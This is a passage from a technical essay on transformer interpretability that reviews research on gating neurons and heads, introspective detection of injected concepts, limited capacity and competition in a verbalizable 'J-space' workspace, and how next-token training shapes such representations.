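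A model could also let a concept in and then remove it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts gated neurons into six classes by how their three weight vectors line up. Neurons in one class, called depletion neurons, remove the direction of the gate vector from the residual stream. For example, a depletion neuron's gate vector could be the J-lens vector for "orange", and its input vector could respond to "this is irrelevant". If "orange" has a strength of 3 and the irrelevance signal is 1, the neuron subtracts $\phi(3)\times 1\approx 2.86$ and leaves 0.14. Without the irrelevance signal, it subtracts nothing. Nobody has checked whether depletion neurons act on J-lens vectors this way.

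The suppression trials on Claude hint at which of these happens. A concept counted as present if it ranked first at any single layer, so one that ranked first in an early workspace layer and later disappeared would still have counted. Calling a concept irrelevant greatly lowered the rate at which it counted as present, so doing this probably kept the concept out or removed it before it ranked first. Telling Claude not to think about a concept may have removed it in later layers without changing the count.

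### Default refusals and known names

Researchers have traced a few inhibitory gates in language models, all of which control an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features that respond to well-known people and things switch off the "can't answer" features. If the name is unfamiliar, they stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer while asking about an invented person, the model made up an answer.

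The question "What sport does this person play?" is the same for a famous name and an unknown one, so the signal that allows an answer here comes from the content. A gate on the workspace could work similarly and let in only what the model recognises with some confidence. This is speculation, because the study predates the J-lens and did not test which concepts entered the J-space.

### Detecting an injected thought

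The injected-thought experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) has produced a more detailed account of an inhibitory gate. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected concept immediately, before its own output could have revealed anything unusual. Some internal mechanism must therefore turn an odd activation into the answer "yes".

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for that mechanism in Google's open-weight model Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts one at a time at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model whether it detected a thought. Most of the localised effect came from the MLP in layer 45. Replacing that MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. Removing whole attention layers one at a time made little difference.

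The researchers examined the MLPs using transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with a large set of sparse features. They picked out the 200 features that pushed hardest towards the answer "No" and called them gates. Many gates are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept's vector. Features in earlier layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers, suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each responds to injections in particular directions. Some are specific to a subject, such as the geology feature that responds when the concept is granite.

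The researchers then tested whether the gates affect detection. During an injection, they reset the gate features to their values from a run without an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" had no such effect. When they copied the gate values from an injected run into a normal one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. For six concepts, removing all the carriers that feed the strongest gate roughly doubled its activity. Removing only the top-ranked few barely changed detection, so the evidence seems to be spread over many features.

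Some injected vectors may push the model towards saying yes to anything, but this simpler explanation can't fully account for detection. Macar and colleagues tested it by injecting the difference between two concept vectors, then the same vector reversed. If detection depended on a push in one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it. Among pairs of readily detected concepts, both triggered it in 23.3% of cases.

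These gates probably act after the concept is already available for report. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer for it, including the claim that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept in 57.7% of trials. It still did so in 46.2% with the gate features reset. Resetting them mostly stopped the model from saying that it had noticed something, but did much less to stop it from naming the concept. The researchers did not measure the J-space, but these results are not what we would expect if the gates controlled entry to it.

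Context can change this kind of default. Macar and colleagues describe a concurrent study of Qwen-32B by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in which the logit lens showed signs of detection in the middle layers although the model almost never reported an injection. Adding accurate information about how introspection works to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. In this case, information visible in the middle layers rarely reached the output until the prompt changed.

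### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found gates among attention heads instead. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token or "none". They read the answer from the model's first output token, so they didn't need another model to judge free-form replies. On average, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

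In each model, the researchers searched the middle layers for a set of 32 "gate" heads that together controlled whether the model reported any position. Copying these heads' outputs from an injected run into a normal run made the model report a position more often, and copying in the other direction made it answer "none" more often. One or two "router" heads in a later layer mainly affected which position the model named. When the researchers forced the router heads to attend to a different position, the model tended to name that position instead.

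The researchers then took a run without an injection and inserted gate-head outputs from an injection at one position and router-head outputs from an injection at another. Gemma named the router heads' position in 40.1% of trials and the gate heads' position in 4.9%. The other two models gave similar results. When the researchers instead set the gate heads to their normal values and left the router heads at their injected ones, the models answered "none" much more often than in an ordinary injected run. The signal for whether to report is therefore largely separate from the signal for what to report, although both groups of heads had some influence on how often the model reported a position.

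The study also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The main change in the gate heads' keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts, but the heads' queries picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times more strongly. So how well a component is aligned with a signal can matter more than the signal's size. The strong but unnamed tense feature in Claude may be another example.

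The two studies' results are compatible, although one places the gates in MLPs and the other in attention heads. Zou and colleagues placed the injection at a token before the answer, so only attention could bring evidence of it to the final position. They also changed heads in several layers at once, whereas Macar and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time, so heads in other layers could compensate. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs, and they note that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation exactly. Both mechanisms could be part of one circuit, in which heads gather the evidence and MLPs turn it into a yes or a no.

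The researchers also use "gate" more loosely in these studies, naming these features and heads for their effect on the answer. Neither study found a single unit that multiplies a content signal by a task signal, as the neuron in the table does.

### Gated attention

An ordinary attention head applies one weight to everything it copies from a token. A gate on the head's output can remove this limit. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention, in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. The best one acts on a head's output $y$ just before the matrix that writes it to the residual stream:

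$$y' = y \odot \sigma(W_\theta\, x_t), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $y$ has 128 entries, or channels, in these models. The function $\sigma$ gives each channel its own factor between 0 and 1, which depends on $x_t$, the residual stream at the position where the head writes.

In the earlier example, a token holds past tense at strength 2 and British spelling at strength 1, and a head gives the token a weight of 0.95. If the two features pass through different channels, the gate can scale them separately. A question about spelling sets the gate inputs to −3 for the tense channel and 3 for the spelling channel, which gives factors of 0.05 and 0.95. The head then writes "past" at 0.09 and "British" at 0.90. A question about when the events happened reverses the factors, and the head writes "past" at 1.81 and "British" at 0.05. Without the gate, selecting a different feature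 for each question would take two heads. The attention weights still determine which token the head reads, after which the gate selects among that token's features.

In the trained models the gates were mostly closed, with an average factor of 0.116. When Qiu and colleagues instead computed the gate at the token that the head reads from, the gates were more open, averaging 0.221, and improved the model less. The researchers suggest that a gate computed at the writing position can filter out context that is irrelevant there. The gates also largely replaced attention sinks. The average share of a head's attention that went to the first token fell from 46.7% without gates to 4.8% with them, presumably because a gated head can reduce its output to almost nothing without moving its attention to that token.

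It is less clear that models use separate channels to select between features. The researchers also tested a gate with one factor for the whole head, which can't change the ratio of "past" to "British". Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 6.03 without gates, 5.79 with one factor per head and 5.76 with one per channel, so most of the improvement came without selection between channels. They did not examine which concepts the gates let through, and Anthropic has not said whether Claude's heads have gates of this kind.

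### How many gates would a model need?

The main difficulty with gating is the number of combinations. A sparse-autoencoder dictionary for one layer can have a million features. If users can make a hundred kinds of request, and each pair of feature and request needs its own neuron, the model needs a hundred million neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

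The model needs far fewer gates if requests share a signal. A hundred different questions might all activate "the count is needed", and the model would then need gates only for the count itself. Neighbouring contents can also share neurons. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line length with about ten overlapping features, so ten neurons with the same gate vector might write any length as a slightly blurred mixture of number words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found roughly this pattern when Claude silently counted a line of 40 characters. The J-lens showed 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty" alongside "forty". This is only weak support, because overlap between the J-lens vectors for similar numbers could produce the same list.

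Attention can share a gate across features more efficiently. A head that turns line-length features into number words could carry every length through the same 128 channels, and a single factor on its output would switch them all on or off together. A head without a gate could nearly do the same by moving its attention to a sink. Inhibitory gates also save neurons, because the model needs them only for content it sometimes has to keep out.

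Work on injected thoughts shows that models use the same gates for different concepts. In Gemma3-27B, different concepts activate different evidence carriers but suppress a common set of gates. The gate heads that Zou and colleagues chose in a task with digit labels also worked when the labels were letters or words. These gates are easier to share than workspace gates because they control only whether the model reports something. A workspace gate must also preserve the content it lets through, such as "46" or "Spanish", so it needs either a separate neuron for each content or a head that can carry many contents without mixing them up.

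A gate shared by all numbers would also let in more than the task needs. A request for the character count should also bring in the number of lines, a date in the passage and any other number the model is representing at that position. We can't tell from the published results whether this happens in Claude, because the researchers counted any two-digit number or number word among the top three. Separating the correct count from other numbers in the same readings would show how selective the gate is.

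## Limited capacity, competition and sharp transitions

If gates alone controlled entry, each concept could enter the workspace regardless of what else was in it. For example, a request for the character count would let in "46" whether or not the model was also representing fruit. But global workspace theory predicts that contents compete. To test this, researchers have to measure how two contents affect each other.

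### How many concepts the J-space holds

The July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two different figures for capacity. To get the larger one, the researchers used sparse decomposition to rebuild activations from J-lens vectors. They added vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than the same step would have with random directions. This happened after almost no vectors in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers and after about 25 in the workspace layers, although the number varied with the context. The vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. That share doesn't limit the number of concepts, since a model could spread the same 10% over five concepts or five hundred.

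Twenty-five vectors may also represent fewer than 25 ideas, because the model may use several words for one idea. To count ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and read the J-lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any workspace layer.

When the list was of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. That number stayed flat as the list grew, and all but the most recent few words dropped out. At the layer 79% of the way through the model, only one or two words were present. Different layers therefore hold different words at the same comma, which raises the total.

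When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were in the J-space after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After "shark" alone, the J-space contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the words that belong to it. These readings don't show 80 separate memories, since the model can't remember words it hasn't read.

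Despite the limit of six, the model also still has access to the other 74 words, because its attention heads can read from the positions where those words occurred. A small workspace at each position therefore limits a transformer less than it would limit a brain, which has no such complete record of the recent past.

### When the category changes

The researchers next gave the model eight animals followed by eight colours. After a single colour, colour words dominated the J-space and most of the animals were gone. In longer lists made of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Within a block, individual words remained present long after the model had read them, so reading more tokens doesn't alone clear them.

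Every comma has its own residual stream, so the animal words could disappear at the new comma without competing with the colour words, even though the colours appear to evict them. The animal words are still present at the earlier commas. The new comma's stream starts without them, so no component has to remove them, and they appear there only if some component writes them. They could be missing simply because heads at the new comma copy from the colour words, or because an MLP there computes that the current category is colours.

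A similarly simple explanation could account for how long words stay in the workspace within a block. Each new animal the model reads supports the animal category, and the category brings "shark" back even if no attention head has copied that word from its original position. The workspace also contains animals the model hasn't read yet, which favours this explanation.

### Holding a concept during arithmetic

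Giving the model two tasks at the same tokens is a better test of competition. The researchers told it to copy a sentence while concentrating either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and the problem 3² − 2. They took the tokens where one task's content was among the top 10 J-lens words and measured how often the other task's content was also in the top 10. For comparison, they calculated the same rate from separate runs where the model had only one of the tasks.

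| Tasks | Rate at which the other content was present | Rate from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and an arithmetic problem | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appear at the same token about as often as they would if they were independent, but a concept and an arithmetic answer almost never do. In one example, fruit words appeared at "ook" in "crookedly" and the arithmetic answer appeared at "on". When the model had to hold fruit and animal concepts together, words for both appeared at "ook".

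Measured over the whole response, the drop was modest because the model could put the two contents at different tokens. Each task's content still reached the top five somewhere in the response in most trials. The arithmetic answer fell the most, from 95% of trials to 72%.

An orange and a cow fit in the workspace together but an orange and a seven do not, so a fixed number of interchangeable places doesn't explain these results. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a task may determine whether its content excludes other content. Alternatively, calculating may bring in more words than holding a concept does. For this problem, the J-space also contains "arithmetic", "nine", "answer" and "equals" at various layers, and together these words could push fruit words down the ranking.

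### Does the ranking create the competition?

Part of the apparent competition may come from the top-25 list, since a word can drop off it without getting weaker. Even if the model represented all 80 unrelated words equally strongly at every comma, at most 25 of them could count as present at one layer. If each word also brought five neighbours onto the list, as "shark" did, four words and their neighbours would fill 24 of the 25 places. The neighbours may therefore be a large part of why only one or two words per layer were measured as present.

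The researchers found the same overall patterns when they varied the cut-off, so the result doesn't depend on the number 25. But every cut-off still involves comparing words with each other.

Two other results are harder to attribute to the ranking. The estimate of 25 active vectors doesn't use a list of fixed length, so it is better evidence that only a few vectors are strong at once. Two held concepts appeared together in a list of only ten words nearly as often as separate runs would predict, so a short list doesn't prevent concepts from appearing together. The ranking remains a possible explanation for the result on the arithmetic problem. Measuring the loading of the fruit words at the tokens where the answer appears would test this explanation.

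### Blending two countries

Competition could also occur between two interpretations of one word. To test this, the researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. A model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, before the first layer. If the embeddings of the two countries are $e_A$ and $e_B$, the blend is

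$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation $h_\alpha$ had moved from its value for pure $B$ towards its value for pure $A$:

$$s(\alpha)=\frac{(h_\alpha-h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure $B$ and 1 for pure $A$ at every layer. In the early layers, it changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth, where the workspace layers begin, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of $\alpha$.

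For an evenly balanced blend, an average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation represents both countries equally, or that half the activations represent one country and half the other. The researchers looked at individual trials to distinguish these cases. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares for the J-space part of the activation had split into two clusters, near 0 and near 1, while many shares for the rest of the activation were still near 0.5. In later layers, the shares for both parts had split, more cleanly for the J-space part.

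The switch developed over a series of layers rather than all at once at the start of the workspace. The range of $\alpha$ over which the share rose from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth, so much of the choice between the countries takes place before the layers where the J-lens gives reliable readings. The range was narrower for the J-space part and reached its minimum earlier, but the difference was modest.

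The experiment is also a more direct test of which content enters the workspace than of whether any content enters, because the input always contains a full word's worth of evidence and one of the two countries wins. A sharp choice between France and China doesn't explain why "past" stays out of the J-space in the paired-question experiment, where nothing comparable takes its place.

### Sharp boundaries without a workspace

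Sharp switching is also common in transformers in general. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended whole activations and looked at the effect on the output. They ran a model on two prompts, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer. They then replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two and measured how far the final-layer activation moved:

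$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert$$

Here $F$ stands for the remaining layers on prompt $p_A$. If the output simply followed the mixture, $d$ would rise in a straight line.

For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in" instead of "very", $d$ stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then was nearly flat again. For two sentences that differed only in whether a book gave off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", $d$ rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that activations fall into stable regions. A small change in an activation affects the output a lot if it crosses a boundary between regions, and barely at all otherwise.

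They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights showed nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Most of these models therefore learn the sharpness rather than getting it from the architecture alone.

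This weakens the case that the country experiment shows a special mechanism for entering the workspace. Training data contains no word that is half France and half China, so a model may treat the blend as a noisy version of one of them. It could do this for any representation, whether or not a workspace exists. The switching outside the J-space in Claude is consistent with this explanation.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues cite the stable regions as a finding about middle layers, but Janiak and colleagues mostly changed the activation after the first layer and always measured the final one. Their results don't show at which depth the sharpness develops, or whether workspace content sharpens before the rest. In Claude, workspace content does sharpen slightly earlier, and that lead is the part of the evidence specific to the J-space.

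### What could make contents compete

The attention softmax is one possible source of competition, because each head has a fixed total weight to divide among the words. Suppose that a head at a comma gives each list word a score 0.5 lower than the next word's. Each weight is then about 0.61 times the next one, and in a long list the last six words get 95% of the total. I chose 0.5 so that the answer would be six, but the example shows that a model can keep a roughly constant number of recent words without a store with six places.

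Softmax explains the other results less well. In the blending experiment, both countries are on the same token, so any weight a head gives that token applies to both. In the two-task experiment, a head that reads more from "citrus fruits" has less weight left for the other instruction, whether that is about farm animals or arithmetic. Softmax alone does not explain why the fruit coexists with the animals but not with the arithmetic answer.

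Inhibitory features could account for that difference. A feature that represents "calculation in progress" might suppress unrelated concepts, while two held concepts might not suppress each other. The depletion neurons described earlier could do the suppressing. Nobody has reported looking for such neurons at the tokens where Claude does arithmetic.

Inhibition can also turn a small difference into a sharp choice. Suppose two countries start at strengths 5 and 4, and each layer reduces each of them by half the other's strength:

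| Layer | Strength of the first country | Strength of the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0 |

The first country wins completely although it started only slightly ahead. With starting strengths of 4 and 5, the second would win. Repeated steps across the model's layers can do what feedback loops do in the brain, though the number of layers limits the number of steps. No layer has to make an all-or-none choice, and information never has to return to an earlier layer.

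Interference between superposed features limits capacity more gradually. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude. If 25 unrelated features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with another feature is typically about $\sqrt{25}/64 \approx 0.08$. With 400 features, it is about 0.31. Interference from 25 features is still small, so random interference alone doesn't explain a limit near that number. However, real J-lens vectors are not random, and they overlap more in the early workspace layers. Interference would also blur all the words in a list, so it doesn't explain why the oldest unrelated words drop out while recent ones stay.

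Normalisation can weaken a content without changing its rank. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length. If two features at right angles have strengths 3 and 4, the vector's length is 5, and the feature at 3 makes up 0.60 of it. If an unrelated feature of strength 12 is added at right angles to both, the length becomes 13 and the same feature makes up only 0.23:

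$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}=0.60, \qquad \frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2+12^2}}\approx 0.23$$

The feature at 4 falls from 0.80 to 0.31 but still ranks above the feature at 3. A neuron that responds only above 0.5 would detect both features before the addition and neither afterwards. Normalisation can therefore affect which contents later components use, though a ranked J-lens list would not show this effect.

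Workspace contents probably don't compete much with each other through normalisation. If the J-space accounts for a tenth of the squared length of an activation, doubling the strength of everything in it makes the whole vector only about 14% longer. Normalisation then makes everything outside the J-space about 12% weaker. A strong feature outside the workspace could affect the workspace's contents more than they affect each other.

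### Ignition and biased competition in the brain

Ignition in the brain is more dramatic. The sudden amplification comes about 250 milliseconds after a visible stimulus and strengthens activity in the circuits that first processed it. Dehaene and Naccache explain in their commentary on the July paper that when a stimulus is so faint that people notice it only some of the time, the brain's responses fall into two groups.

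Dehaene and Naccache wrote their first draft before Anthropic had run the blending and two-task experiments, and concluded that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated." They proposed showing a model an image at increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, early layers should respond more and more strongly as contrast rises, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. They also proposed testing whether holding one concept interferes with another. They later accepted that Anthropic's new results point to limited capacity, but said it was still unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

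They thought the estimate of 25 concepts was high, since human working memory is usually said to hold three or four items. They suspected that the method inflates the estimate by counting several words for one object or scene, and suggested that the J-space might hold a single overall "state of mind". The list results partly support them, since a whole category can fill the J-space. But it can also hold about six unrelated words across the layers, which is more than a single topic.

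The blending experiment also differs from the one they proposed. It weakens one country while strengthening another, whereas their image would go from barely visible to clear with no rival. A sharp switch between two countries doesn't show whether a word without a rival would enter the J-space gradually or suddenly. Blending "France" with an uninformative embedding could test this and would match the proposed experiment more closely.

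Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mention another possible sign of ignition. Sparse-autoencoder features that align with the J-space are active less often than average, at least in the later workspace layers, but more strongly when they are active. All-or-none entry into the workspace would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler difference in content, because most passages involve syntax and few involve any particular abstract concept.

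Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether the workspace helps to hold content across a delay. In animals, learning to connect two events separated by a second or two appears to require conscious access, while learning to connect overlapping events does not. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested testing this in Claude with sequences whose first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river" after some unrelated words. In preliminary results, deleting the J-space impaired the prediction when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. If these results are confirmed, the model may keep a word in the workspace longer when that word helps predict a later one, or bring it back when needed.

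Biased competition is another account of selection in the brain, and it doesn't require a sudden switch. Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed it in 1995 to explain visual attention. When two objects fall in the part of the image that a neuron responds to, they compete to influence its firing. The neuron's response to the pair is often between its responses to each object alone, and attending to one object moves the response towards the one that object would produce alone. If a neuron fires 40 times a second for one object and 10 times for the other, it might fire 25 times for both, and closer to 40 when the person attends to the first.

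An attention head does something similar when it takes a weighted average over tokens and a task signal shifts the weights. This matches the known parts of a transformer more closely than ignition does, but it doesn't cover competition between contents on the same token.

### Measuring ignition across layers

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tested for ignition in smaller models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2. He trained linear probes to detect properties such as grammatical correctness at each layer, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

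$$\text{accuracy}(\ell)=y_{\min}+\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise, and $\beta$ is its steepness, which Rahbar calls the Ignition Index. The average $\beta$ was 113.1 for real labels and 11.8 when he shuffled them, so the probes were detecting properties of the text. The average was 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a model without attention.

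The curve shows how suddenly a property becomes detectable from one layer to the next, whereas ignition in the brain concerns how suddenly the response changes as a stimulus gets stronger. If a single layer computes a property, the curve will be steep even if that layer responds smoothly to stronger evidence. Many of the properties were also grammatical, and Claude seems to keep most of its grammatical features outside the J-space.

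Rahbar varied the strength of the input by masking words, adding noise to the embeddings or replacing content words. He predicted that stronger inputs would produce steeper curves, but the results did not confirm this. The steepness values are also hard to interpret. In his formula, the rise from 10% to 90% takes $4.39/\beta$ layers, where $\beta$ is the steepness. That is 0.03 layers for a steepness of 130 and 0.06 for 68.7. With only one measurement per layer, both rises look like a single step, so the difference between the two averages is weak evidence of how sharp a typical transition is.

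### Networks built to compete

The blogger izaktait argues in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* that the J-space is a working memory and can't be a global workspace, because a standard transformer has no separate units to compete and no feedback to earlier layers. This description is fair, although the heads and neurons within a layer do work in parallel, and later layers can repeat a computation that an earlier one began. Even so, suppression across successive layers could produce competition.

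Other researchers have built competition into the network from the start. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Anirudh Goyal and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with several specialist modules and a small shared memory. At each step the network compares queries from the memory with a key from each specialist, much as in an attention head. Only the few specialists with the best matches can write to the memory. All the specialists then read the updated memory and use it in their next computation.

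Suppose two specialists have scores of 3.0 and 2.9, and only one may write. The first writes its result. If the second's score rises to 3.1, it replaces the first completely. The sharp transition comes from a rule that the designers chose.

A transformer's residual stream has no such rule. Two components can add results to the vector at strengths 3.0 and 2.9, and both results remain there until a later component suppresses one or fails to pass it on. In Goyal's network, researchers can also compare the scores to see why one specialist wrote to the memory and another did not, but nobody has found a component in Claude that computes such a score for the J-space.

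## What training settles in advance

Nobody has found a component that scores features for entry to the J-space, perhaps because none exists. Training may instead have determined in advance which features enter. Where writing a feature along a word's direction helped the model predict later text, training would have strengthened the weights that wrote it there. Features that didn't help in that form would have stayed in whatever form their own circuits used. The finished model would then contain many separate sets of weights, each writing particular features into the J-space.

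Dehaene and Naccache point out that training doesn't explicitly promote a workspace, and that one appears anyway because it is useful for flexible planning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the workspace would consist of words because a language model can act only by producing tokens. Later circuits therefore need little translation to use a representation that is already close to the vocabulary. If they are right, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace.

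### From a later token back to an earlier position

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Training computes the gradient of the total loss, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

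The loss at a later position $t'$ can change what the model writes at an earlier position $t$, because attention connects the two. Suppose a head at $t'$ gives $t$ the weight $A_{t't}$ and produces the output $o$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the later loss $L_{t'}$ with respect to that output. The part of the gradient that reaches the residual stream at $t$ through this head is

$$A_{t't}\left[\,W_{OV}^{\top}g+\frac{g\cdot(W_{OV}x_t-o)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_K^{\top}q_{t'}\right]$$

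The first term in the brackets concerns what the head copies from $t$, and the second concerns how well the key at $t$ matches the query. The attention weight multiplies both, so if the head gives $t$ a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the training signal is 50 times weaker, other things being equal. Training therefore has little effect on what a position computes for later tokens until some later head reads from that position.

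The same chain of derivatives connects training with the J-lens. Let $p_w$ be the probability that the model gives to word $w$ at $t'$, and let $y_w$ be 1 for the word that actually comes next and 0 for all others. If we follow every path from that prediction back to $x_t$, and leave out the final rescaling, the change in $x_t$ that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L_{t'}}{\partial x_t}=\sum_w (y_w-p_w)\,u_w$$

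Here $u_w$ is the direction at $t$ that raises the score of $w$ at $t'$ in this prompt. Averaging $u_w$ over many prompts and positions gives the J-lens vector $v_w$. If the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.6 and "six" 0.3, and "eight" comes next, the signal pushes towards the direction for "eight" with weight 0.4 and away from the direction for "six" with weight 0.3.

When a model completes a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, later layers turn the concept "spider" into a number, so the direction that makes "eight" more likely may lie close to the general "spider" vector. In another text, the next word is "spider". A direction that helps predict both words gets a training signal from both texts, while a format that only one circuit can read gets a signal from only one. This would favour the shared, nameable format that the J-lens detects. However, this argument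 rests only on the form of the gradient and doesn't show how Claude's "spider" vector formed.

### Preparing for later tokens, or reusing what is there

Later positions can also use information that an earlier position computed for its own prediction. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at the present token that is useful only for predicting later tokens.

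"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models compute features specifically for later predictions (pre-caching) or whether the features that help the current prediction also happen to help later ones (breadcrumbs). It uses myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each later loss to earlier positions. The model can still read from those positions, but it isn't trained to store anything there for later use. The results for small models such as GPT-2 pointed to breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more as models grew, and it was no longer negligible in larger ones.

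Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third possibility. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear at others that have no use for it. They split the training gradient for a given layer and position $t$ into three parts:

$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla L_t-\nabla L_t^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t'>t}\left(\nabla L_{t'}-\nabla L_{t'}^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s}\nabla L_s^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

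The label "sg" marks a gradient computed with the path through $x_t$ blocked. The direct part comes from the next token, the pre-cached part from later tokens that depend on $x_t$, and the shared part from everything that doesn't pass through $x_t$.

In one toy task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first half. Recording that the previous token was "A" doesn't help a model predict the random half, but the model needs that information to predict the second half. Two-layer models never learned the task under myopic training, which removes the training signal from later tokens to earlier positions. The first layer has to mark the tokens that follow "A" so that the second layer can use the marks, and without that signal it doesn't learn to mark them.

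Rofin and colleagues then trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any moment, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The researchers measured how much each part of the gradient, summed over training, pushed the model towards its final representation of both kinds of square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
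|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Pre-caching contributed a little to the model's representation of squares that don't affect the next move, and weight sharing contributed more. Much of what the model represents beyond what it needs for the next move is therefore a side effect of using the same weights at every token. If the same is true of Claude, some content may enter the J-space in contexts where it has never lowered the loss, because the weights that write it were useful in other contexts.

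The word "Spanish" enters the J-space even when Claude is only continuing a Spanish passage. If the continuation doesn't depend on the word, it is unlikely to be a breadcrumb. Pre-caching for a possible question about the language could explain its presence, and so could weight sharing.

However, Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively the same results when they built the J-lens from effects on the present token alone. The same J-space directions seem to serve both present and later predictions, so we can't tell from a J-lens reading which of the two the model learned to write a concept for.

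How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's computation before its first output token reveals about the tokens that follow. In strings generated by a formal grammar, where local rules govern most tokens, this computation revealed mainly the next few. In path-finding problems, it also revealed a comparatively large amount about later steps, even in models trained only to predict the next token. The training account predicts this difference, but breadcrumbs could reveal later tokens just as pre-cached features could.

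### What post-training adds

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, which produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared a production model with its base model and found that the J-space was present and in use before post-training. Predicting text is therefore enough to produce a workspace, but post-training changes what enters it and when.

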